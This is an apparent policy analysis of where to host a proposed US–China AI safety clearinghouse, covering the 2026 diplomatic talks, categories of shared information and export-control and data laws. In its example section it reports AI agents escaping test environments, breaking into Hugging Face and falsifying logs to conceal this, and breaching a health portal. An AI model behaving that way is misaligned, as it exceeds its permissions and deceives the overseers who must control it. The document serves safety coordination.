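# Choosing a host for a US–China AI safety clearinghouse: Singapore, Switzerland or an international organization

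## What the clearinghouse would do and what already exists

An AI safety clearinghouse for the United States and China would receive safety information from AI laboratories in both countries and pass it between them under agreed rules. It is only a proposal. Neither government has announced one, and no state is known to have offered to host it. The idea is proposed because companies in the two countries build similar systems, so a dangerous fault found in one country may well exist in the other, but the people who find it have no regular way to tell those who need to know.

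The clearinghouse would need a host, meaning the state or international organization under whose law and protection it works. The right host depends on what the clearinghouse is supposed to do and how much of that the two governments already do themselves.

### An example

Suppose an American laboratory is testing an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own by using computers and the internet. The engineers discover that two days earlier the agent got out of its test environment and into someone else's computers. Agents have already done this. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, cites a Reuters report that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health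 data portal.

The laboratory fixes the security flaw and wants to warn Chinese laboratories, which it suspects will run into the same failure. A useful warning includes the agent's task, the barrier it got past, how it hid its actions and what to look for in the logs. The laboratory also wants to withhold details such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), the training method, the victim's name and perhaps its own name. It can't fully separate what it wants to share from what it wants to withhold, because a competitor who reads how the agent got out also learns something about the agent's capabilities.

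The clearinghouse would pass reports and questions between the two laboratories. The American laboratory files a report, which makes it a depositor, the term for any laboratory or agency that gives the clearinghouse information. Staff check that the report makes sense, remove whatever the rules forbid and send the rest to the Chinese laboratories. If an engineer in Hangzhou wants to know whether the agent had internet access by design, the clearinghouse forwards the question to the depositor, which can answer or decline. The clearinghouse keeps the original report. Choosing a host is difficult mainly because courts, regulators and intelligence services in several countries would have reasons to want those originals.

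### Official talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted solely to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Biden administration's delegation raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round. The most likely explanation is that they had come to discuss different things.

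The subject came up again two years later, when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two governments described the result differently. According to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, with discussions likely to begin within four to eight weeks. Trump mentioned "guardrails".

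The dialogue began in September. The Chinese commerce ministry said it took place during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the talks in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report of the same briefing. The officials who handle tariffs and rare earths therefore also handle AI safety.

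Days later Xi Jinping came to Washington, and on 26 September the two governments announced the bilateral incident channel, a direct line between them for warnings about serious AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) records. The White House said that the wider dialogue would meet again by November, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text has "AI".)

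The announcement gave almost none of the details needed to make the channel work. Before the leaders met again, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted the investor Stephen Wu asking whether the text defined an "incident" and who would operate each end of the channel. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described plans for the dialogue, including a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the channel was already running.

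Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, beside the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three things came out of it on AI:

- The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, in a meeting that The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described as producing no major breakthrough.
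- Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, noted that nobody had explained what these would contain, when they would appear or how they would apply.
- Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

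None of this specifies a trigger, a staff or a procedure for the incident channel. The leaders' meeting was perhaps never the place to settle those details, and the working-level dialogue was a separate event. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, gave the dialogue's date as 27 November, with preparations running through the trade consultations. That date rests on a single report. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary of 24 November on what the two countries should discuss next, described the session as still to come that month. As of that week, the two leaders had agreed to the channel, but its working rules had not been published and quite possibly had not been written.

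### Three different jobs

People who call for the United States and China to "share AI safety information" can mean at least three things, which require different people, speeds and degrees of trust.

**Urgent government warnings** are needed when an AI system from one country is causing damage in the other, or is about to, and the second government may mistake this for an attack. An official with authority in one government has to reach a counterpart with authority in the other within hours at most. The message can be short, but the recipient has to believe it.

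In an **exchange between laboratories**, engineers tell each other what went wrong and how to check for it. A delay of a few days usually does little harm. The exchange is most useful when reports are detailed and numerous, and above all when they include near misses, where a system did something alarming but nobody got hurt.

In joint safety research, researchers from both countries work on one problem for months. For example, they design a test of whether an agent will try to leave its test environment, and each side runs the test on its own models. They need shared methods and some agreement on which results to disclose.

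The bilateral incident channel is for the government warnings. People who have thought about its triggers set them high, which is probably right for that purpose. Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems such as a model's gradual decline in performance. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the two sides to concentrate on events that do grave damage to people or economies, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close.

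The agent that got out on a Sunday and did no damage would not meet either standard. It might meet a lower one that Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggested to VOA: an agent gaining unauthorized access to internet resources in the United States or China. That would cover the Hugging Face break-in. Read literally, it would exclude the Australian health portal case, even though the fault in the agent would interest a Chinese laboratory just as much. A government threshold depends on who was harmed and how badly, but laboratories would want to know whether their own systems share the flaw, and they can learn as much from a harmless escape as from a disastrous one.

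Even when an event crosses the threshold, the notice goes to a government. Chinese officials then decide whether any engineer in China learns how the agent got out.

Joint research is even further off. The closest item on the official agenda is Bessent's hope, quoted in The Straits Times, that the two sides will "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That would be useful, but it would involve officials comparing methods rather than doing research together. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips and rented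 computing power in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. A clearinghouse planned around joint research would probably stall before it opened, but one planned around the exchange between laboratories could add research later if the exchange went well.

### The case for a direct line and nothing more

A sceptic can accept all this and still see no reason to involve a third country or an international organization. Karson and Koh make the best-developed case for that view in their IAPS proposal, which they published after the Beijing summit and before the September announcement as a provisional preview of a longer study. They argue for a government channel rather than against a clearinghouse, but their reasons for keeping the channel bilateral also apply to a clearinghouse.

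Proponents argue that the United States and China lead in advanced AI and that a channel between only two parties would have fewer agendas to reconcile. They would limit it to technical facts about incidents and exclude attribution, intelligence and disputes over AI governance. Participation would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments, so neither side would give the other an advantage by joining. Civilian agencies would run the channel because military contacts tend to be the first to suffer when relations worsen. Officials would also use it for routine exchanges between emergencies, so that it is already working when an incident occurs.

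Under Karson and Koh's proposal, the State Department would lead on the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI developers. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a communications office for arms-control notices. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead AI regulator, or the CAC might take charge itself. None of this requires a new treaty organization, a building or negotiations with a host state over immunities, and Karson and Koh count it among the cheapest tools either government has.

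Politics also helps Karson and Koh's case, because Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and a two-party phone line is much easier to defend against the charge of globalism than an office in Geneva. They still want the channel to be able to take in more participants later.

This seems right for government warnings. A warning is useful only if it arrives quickly from someone who can speak for the sending state, and a third party would have to relay it and possibly translate it.

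### Unanswered calls and reluctant laboratories

The usual objection is that the two governments have a poor record of answering each other's calls, which Karson and Koh describe themselves. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China left the Defense Telephone Link, a separate line between the militaries, unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. Calls on that line also require 48 hours' notice.

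The two older episodes are more worrying for AI. In each, Washington called an event an accident and Beijing had reasons to doubt it. An agent loose in another country's power grid would present the same problem. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in a passage quoted by The Straits Times, that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Karson and Koh propose civilian staff, a narrow scope and constant use, which might make the new line more reliable than the old ones. The decision to put the AI dialogue inside the trade consultations works against that. Karson and Koh warn that China may seek concessions in return for taking part in a channel. That is easier to do when the same officials are negotiating tariffs in the same round of talks.

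Still, the unanswered calls are a weaker argument for a third-party host than its supporters might hope. A clearinghouse in Singapore or Switzerland cannot speak for the US government. If China does not believe the US government's account of an accident, a memorandum from a neutral office is unlikely to settle the matter quickly.

A third party does make a difference in the exchange between laboratories, which does not depend on anyone answering a call. Reports can go out every week even when ministers are not speaking, provided that neither government orders its companies to stop. The laboratories' own incentives also matter more here. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring the big AI companies to report serious incidents. A channel that is voluntary between states would thus depend on mandatory reporting at home, and companies that are required to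 report tend to disclose only what the rule demands, so few will volunteer near misses.

The choice of agencies may make laboratories more reluctant to report failures. The CAC oversees the security assessment that Chinese models go through before release, so a Chinese laboratory that reported a bad failure through it would be disclosing that failure to its own regulator. The CAC is also both a Party organ and a state body, and an American laboratory might hesitate to send it a description of an agent's escape, even through the State Department. This argument is based on what the agencies do, not on testimony from laboratories, and some companies may prefer a government channel for the legal protection it gives them. Triolo himself thought that the durability of an incident channel would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

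A laboratory could also publish its findings directly. For many faults this is better, and laboratories should not use a clearinghouse as an excuse to stay silent. But publication informs attackers and defenders on the same day, and it publicly ties the company to the failure. Private reporting matters most for weaknesses that other laboratories have not yet fixed.

The case for a third-party host is therefore narrower than the phrase "US–China AI clearinghouse" suggests. The two governments can warn each other of emergencies directly if they finish building the line they have announced. A neutral host would be justified only if laboratories gave it information they would not tell a ministry, which they will do only if they believe no ministry can later obtain the files.

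## Deciding what the host must provide

The choice of host depends on what the clearinghouse keeps in its files, because some files need more protection from a court than others. A list of emergency phone numbers needs little, but few hosts could offer the protection needed by exact instructions for getting an AI agent past a security barrier.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. (The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.)

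- Information sharing is continuous and runs in all directions. Companies, researchers and governments exchange findings so that everyone can prevent future failures.
- Incident reporting runs one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets a set definition. Usually a law or an order requires it.
- Incident response means containing the damage and recovering while the incident is still going on. Most of this work falls to the company's own engineers, lawyers and security staff.

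The clearinghouse would handle voluntary sharing. It could not compel anyone to report, and it would not send engineers to stop a runaway agent. It could also take in near misses, which the Forum thinks are generally better suited to voluntary sharing than to formal reporting. Karson and Koh make the same distinctions for their government channel, but they call its messages "notifications" because "reporting" sounds like regulation.

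The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and the European Commission issued a template for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Reporting rules usually set a deadline, so a dated file at the clearinghouse could show that a company knew of an incident well before it told the regulator. A host state with such a law would have to exempt deposits from it.

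Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared information under a voluntary agreement since March 2025. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum says the sharing has led to concrete improvements but gives no figures. All six members are American companies or belong to one, yet they needed special legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, and a US–China clearinghouse would start with much less trust.

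### Four classes of information

| Class | Who a leak would harm | How fast it must move |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details and bare alerts | The people listed, and the company if news of an alert gets out early | Minutes to hours |
| Incident reports without technical secrets | The depositor and the victim of the incident | Days |
| Test results and safety methods | Often nobody; the depositor, if results show what its model can do | Weeks or months |
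| Details that would help an attacker or a competitor | Anyone running a system with the same flaw, and the depositor | Hours if others are exposed; otherwise there is no hurry |

A bare alert gives the time, the kind of event and someone to call. Delaying it is more dangerous than leaking it, because a government that hasn't been alerted may mistake a malfunction for an attack. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, raises the same worry from the Chinese side in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The bilateral incident channel is meant to carry such alerts, so the clearinghouse would need only a list of engineers to contact.

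Incident reports are the main reason to have a clearinghouse, and the two sides would probably not contribute equally at first. *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025), a review of thirty companies by the American Security Project, an advocacy think tank, found that 60 per cent of the American firms and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on novel risks. American officials could take that as a reason to stay out. However, companies that don't publish their failures might still report them privately, and a private channel may make the most difference for companies that publish nothing.

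Safety methods are easier to share than incident reports because they describe how to test any model, while an incident report describes what went wrong at one company. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists the two as separate forms of cooperation and describes a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal evaluations on the other's public models. An American and a Chinese laboratory could do much the same without storing anything sensitive with a host.

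Governments may also do some of this work. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges on model risk assessment between technical experts in government agencies, and Bessent has a plan to compare testing practices.

But some test results are dangerous to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve national security information that could leak to the other side. A result showing that a model can help someone make a pathogen belongs in the fourth class, even if the form labels it differently.

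That fourth class is the hardest to handle. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) identifies three ways in which spreading knowledge about AI capabilities could do harm: institutions may refuse to let their people take part, faster progress may leave less time for safety work, and reckless or malicious actors may learn to build powerful systems. It advises organizers of meetings to discourage technical specifics and stick to conceptual issues. That advice is of limited use to a clearinghouse, because an incident report without specifics doesn't help anyone find the fault.

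Attack details can also be the most urgent material if other laboratories run systems with the same unfixed flaw. The depositor could send them directly to the laboratories at risk, or wait to share them until everyone has fixed the flaw. Either way, the clearinghouse would not need to keep a readable copy.

### Tests a host must pass

Six tests follow from this. A host that fails any of the first three is unsuitable, however well it does on the others.

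The host needs **acceptance by both capitals**, meaning that neither government forbids its laboratories to deposit information or its citizens to work at the clearinghouse. A formal endorsement would help, but the clearinghouse could work without one. If either government refuses, only one country's laboratories will take part, and American laboratories already have the Forum for sharing information with each other.

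Guest and colleagues name Singapore and Switzerland as relatively neutral places for safety dialogues because both have fairly good relations with the United States and China. Good relations help, but they may not be enough for hosting an archive, since the host may have to refuse requests from a friendly government for years, whereas a meeting lasts only a few days. The host's other work could matter too, because Washington would probably be warier of a host known for regulating AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

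**Resistance to compelled disclosure.** Compelled disclosure means handing over information because a court, regulator or security service orders it. How much protection the host must provide depends on what the clearinghouse holds. Ordinary confidentiality rules are probably enough for contact details and safety methods. For incident reports that name companies, the host must be able to prevent its own courts and police from obtaining the files. This normally requires inviolability of archives, which legally bars the host state from searching, seizing or demanding them.

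Even a legal bar may not be enough to protect attack details, because it would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing files, and the host's own service might be tempted to do the same. It seems doubtful that any host could secure a large store of unfixed flaws, which is the best argument for not creating one.

**Entry for staff of both nationalities.** American and Chinese engineers must both be able to get visas, work in the same office and read the same files. If only one country's engineers can see the original reports, the other country's laboratories will reasonably suspect that they are giving away more than they get back. However, Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections on average than those from American institutions, and a host's security service may object to some applicants. The clearinghouse could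 operate despite an occasional refusal, but not if the host regularly turned away one side's engineers.

### Tests that are matters of degree

**Technical competence** is partly something the clearinghouse can hire. It still helps if officials in the host state or organization have dealt with AI incidents before. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses jurisdictions on five points:

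- an official channel for reporting AI incidents
- a legal duty to report them
- explicit coverage of near misses or other warning signs
- formal arrangements for passing the information on to other institutions or the public
- published records, since 2024, of particular incidents that officials received or handled.

The records are the best evidence for this purpose because they show that officials have done the work, not just promised to. Coverage of near misses also counts in a host's favour. The legal duty to report may be a sign of expertise, but it could also discourage deposits unless the law exempts them.

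**Setup speed** matters because laboratories are having these failures now. But a quick start often means weaker legal protection, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that arrangements made now will be hard to revise after a major incident. A sensible compromise would be to start by exchanging safety methods, which need little protection, and accept incident reports once the legal terms are in place.

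**Survival of a political break** is also a matter of degree, because no host can stop Washington or Beijing from ordering its laboratories to withdraw. At a minimum, if one side leaves, the files it has already deposited must remain protected. Beyond that, hosts differ in how exposed they are to other disputes. Karson and Koh explain, for example, that the defence phone line became unusable during the Pelosi dispute because China cancelled the military dialogues around it. A clearinghouse could be disrupted in the same way if its host also runs unrelated US–China negotiations.

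Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when it meets regularly, keeps a narrow scope and has practical or strategic value for both. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, an arrangement for military talks on safety at sea. The host has the most influence over the regularity of meetings and the scope, since it can provide a permanent office and decline to add other business.

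### A sample incident report

Suppose the American laboratory from the earlier example, whose agent got out of its test environment, fills in a form with ten fields. The fields here are invented for illustration, but Karson and Koh suggest basing a shared template on existing work such as the common reporting framework of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries.

| Field | Class | Test it makes harder |
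|---|---|---|
| 1. Case number and duty engineer | Alert | None, unless the engineer's name identifies the laboratory |
| 2. Date and time | Incident report | Compelled disclosure: a regulator could use it to prove late reporting |
| 3. Laboratory's name | Incident report | Compelled disclosure; survival of a break |
| 4. Model and version | Incident report | Compelled disclosure, because it reveals the laboratory |
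| 5. Agent's task | Incident report | Technical competence: staff must spot hidden secrets |
| 6. What the agent did, in plain words | Incident report | Technical competence: staff must judge whether the account is plausible |
| 7. Victim's name | Incident report | Compelled disclosure: the victim may sue |
| 8. Signs to look for in the logs | Safety method | Technical competence |
| 9. Result of a repeat test: 7 escapes in 200 runs | Test result | Acceptance: the figure says something about the model's ability |
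| 10. Exact steps past the barrier | Attack detail | Acceptance, compelled disclosure and staff entry |

If the clearinghouse keeps all ten fields, there may be no adequate host. Both governments would have to accept that the other's citizens could read working instructions for an attack, and intelligence services everywhere would want the file.

If the laboratory leaves out field 10, the clearinghouse becomes a much less attractive target for spies, but a court or regulator could still use the file against the laboratory. The host would therefore need to provide strong legal immunity for the archive, which rules out an ordinary private association under local law. An international organization with protected files or a state willing to grant similar protection might be suitable.

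If the laboratory also leaves out fields 3 and 7, the two names, a court order would reveal only that an unnamed company's agent entered an unnamed victim's computers, along with the other details in the account. An ordinary association could perhaps hold this account safely in any state that both governments accept and that admits both groups of engineers. With three fields omitted, legal immunity is no longer essential, and the choice between hosts depends mainly on competence, speed and durability.

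An anonymous form would have to leave out more than names, because the model's version would identify the laboratory and the exact date might identify the victim if it has announced a breach. The form would need to give only the month, a general description of the model, and a numbered mailbox in place of the duty engineer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes anonymization, aggregation and access controls to share incidents without exposing proprietary information. Aggregation, which combines many cases into totals, works badly when only a handful of companies could have built the agent. Readers may still guess who deposited the report, although a guess is weaker evidence than a signed report.

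Anonymity also makes false reports easier. Cryptographic methods can let a member prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing its identity, but they can't show that its report is true. To check a report, staff would have to ask questions through the mailbox and try the repeat test on other models. A report can also lose so much detail that it becomes useless. The Frontier Model Forum warns about low-value information that arrives without context, and a laboratory with cautious lawyers could easily submit a lot of it.

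The seven-field version still seems the right one to plan around. An engineer in Hangzhou can learn from it what happened, what to look for and how to test for it, and the clearinghouse can add fields later if participants come to trust the exchange. The laboratory should make the deletions itself before filing, because a host cannot hand over information the clearinghouse never received. The laboratory would keep the full record, which its own government may still be able to demand.

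## American and Chinese laws that follow the information abroad

A neutral host can protect only the copy of a report on its own territory. The laboratory that wrote the report keeps the original at home, and the laboratories that receive it store copies in the other country. American or Chinese law covers all of those copies, as well as the laboratories' engineers. Some of these laws restrict what a laboratory may send abroad, and others let officials or litigants demand information wherever it is.

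### What the United States counts as an export

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They cover goods and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An email or a conversation can therefore be an export. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt.

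The same reasoning applies abroad under the EAR, with some exceptions. If a Chinese engineer at a clearinghouse in Geneva opened a file containing controlled American technology, that would count as a re-export to China. The host could let the engineer enter the country and work there, but the engineer would still need an American licence or exemption to read the file.

The EAR does not cover technology once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). BIS also excludes the results of fundamental research that researchers intend to publish. Neither exclusion covers a clearinghouse's private reports, because the clearinghouse's purpose is to keep them within a restricted group. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about laboratories' confidential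 test results.

### Incident reports and test results

The EAR control technology for developing "intrusion software", which is roughly software that defeats a computer's protections to take data or change what the computer does. An account of how an agent got past a security barrier could count as such technology. But a note to the rule in the eCFR excludes technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, the excluded technology falls into EAR99, a residual category that needs no licence for most recipients.

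As DLA Piper (2021) quotes the definitions, both terms cover communication with people or organizations "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation". A clearinghouse that coordinates repairs would fit these definitions, but one that collects reports for research might not. The clearinghouse's charter should therefore make repairing flaws an official task.

This exclusion has gaps. It covers technology, and Law360 (2022) found that the wider licence exception for cybersecurity items has no similar general allowance for government recipients in a group of countries that includes China. A Chinese company might therefore be able to receive a testing tool that a Chinese ministry could not. Commerce also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that cannot receive even EAR99 technology without a licence, and it added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025. National Law Review's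 *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that American government evaluators judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. A clearinghouse that had to exclude Z.ai would lack one of the laboratories it most needs.

Results of tests for weapons knowledge are harder to share. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the EAR cover proprietary information on producing Nipah virus or ricin, and that the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technical data. A licence under either can take a month or more, while laboratories try to finish their evaluations in weeks. The agencies that administer these rules can also authorize repeated transfers to named recipients for several years.

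The EAR require no licence to share some biological technology within the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. Switzerland is a member, but Singapore and China are not. An American laboratory could therefore deposit certain results in Switzerland without a licence but still be unable to let the Chinese staff read them. The State Department's policy is to deny ITAR licences for China, so they are not a realistic option. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a safe harbour for evaluations but suggest it might cover only people from low-risk jurisdictions, which presumably excludes China.

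### A control imposed by letter

Even a careful reading of the rules may soon be out of date. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), the information came from an Amazon researcher and reached officials through Amazon's chief executive.

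A clearinghouse would handle information such as jailbreak reports. In this case, a jailbreak report reached the government, and a company lost two products worldwide because of it. Anthropic said the technique had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Whether or not Anthropic was right, a laboratory's lawyers now have reason to worry about where a safety report ends up.

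Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 requirement on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). However, National Law Review described Mythos in July as still limited to approved American institutions. The order never appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. A customer sued to overturn the requirement. The letter concerned models, but nothing obvious would stop Commerce from trying the same method on technical reports.

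### The November rule on chips and rented computing power

BIS took its next large step on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, with an interim rule on advanced chips. The rule requires a licence when the supplier knows the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore and four other countries, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States, provided BIS receives monthly reports.

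The rule doesn't restrict written incident reports, but it would matter if the clearinghouse let Chinese laboratories run tests on its computers. Two hundred repeat runs of an escape test would probably need far fewer than 750 chips, but the threshold applies to the total computing power that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides to Chinese companies. A clearinghouse that rented space in a busy commercial data centre could therefore be affected by other customers' licensing problems. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for Chinese companies.

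The same rule removed a Biden-era control on model weights that the government had never enforced. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether Commerce has the legal authority for everything in the rule, since Congress has not passed a bill expressly letting it control remote access. It also notes BIS's unusual statement that the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council.

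### American demands for copies

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act) of 2018 requires companies under American jurisdiction that store or transmit other people's data to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to valid legal process, wherever it is stored. Prosecutors normally need a judge's warrant to obtain the contents of files.

If a clearinghouse in Geneva stored its files with an American cloud company, American prosecutors could obtain a Hangzhou laboratory's report by serving a warrant on the company, without asking anyone in Switzerland. The CLOUD Act gives providers a specific right to object based on foreign law only if the foreign state has an agreement with Washington under the Act, as Britain and Australia do. Otherwise, a provider has to rely on a court's general willingness to respect foreign law.

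The clearinghouse can largely solve this problem by running its own servers or by encrypting the files with keys that the cloud company doesn't hold. Neither measure protects the original in San Francisco, because an American court can order the laboratory to hand it over.

The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, is easier to avoid. It prohibits or restricts certain transactions that would give China, or people and companies tied to it, access to large amounts of Americans' personal data. The thresholds include genomic data on more than 100 people and health or financial data on more than 10,000. The rule applies even if the data is anonymized or encrypted. A free exchange of reports may not count as a covered transaction, and the seven-field report contains no personal records. But raw logs from an agent that broke into an American hospital might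 contain thousands of them, so laboratories should keep the logs and share only a description of the relevant entries.

Antitrust law limits what the laboratories may discuss. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court can treat an exchange of prices or release dates between competitors as evidence of such an agreement. Technical warnings about flaws carry much less risk. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. An agreement among laboratories to delay a model until they had fixed a flaw would be much riskier, even if the delay were sensible. Laboratories can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, but the letter would not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

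### What China restricts and what it can demand

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Laws that restrict gathering or handing over evidence for foreign authorities in this way are called blocking statutes. In serious cases a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business licence.

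Filing an ordinary report with the clearinghouse would probably not breach Article 36, because the clearinghouse would be neither a court nor a police force. But if a prosecutor in the host state questions the clearinghouse and its staff forward the questions to the laboratory in Hangzhou, the laboratory needs Beijing's permission to answer. Switzerland also has blocking statutes, but they would govern only evidence in Switzerland.

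China's data-export rules may also restrict sending the report abroad. "Important data" is data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. It may leave China only after a security assessment by the CAC, the lead AI regulator. The CAC has 45 working days from accepting an application to complete the assessment, and can extend that period. Since March 2024, companies have not had to seek an assessment for data as "important" unless the authorities have notified them or publicly announced that it is. This makes an ordinary incident report easier to send, though a cautious laboratory would probably still ask the authorities first.

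China has separate rules for software flaws. Regulations from 2021 forbid people who find flaws in network products from giving unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. The exact steps for getting past a barrier could easily fall under that ban, but the seven-field report leaves them out. Makers of network products must also report flaws in them to China's industry ministry within two days. If a Hangzhou laboratory learned of a flaw in its own software from an American report, it might have to tell the ministry by that deadline.

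Technical content can also fall under China's Export Control Law of 2020. According to Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues (2026), the law covers transfers out of China, re-exports and related services to foreigners, and its dual-use category could arguably cover nearly all cutting-edge technology. They also find that Beijing prefers flexible tools to blanket bans where it wants research to remain open. Officials could therefore approve a safety exchange, but they would decide how much to allow.

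China's state-secrets and counter-espionage laws are the most serious problem for individual engineers. State secrets can include scientific and technological matters. The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, also covers illegally providing foreigners with documents or data related to "national security and interests", even when these are not state secrets. An engineer cannot reliably tell in advance whether these laws cover a model's escape rate. Written approval from the right ministry would protect that engineer better than any immunity a host could offer.

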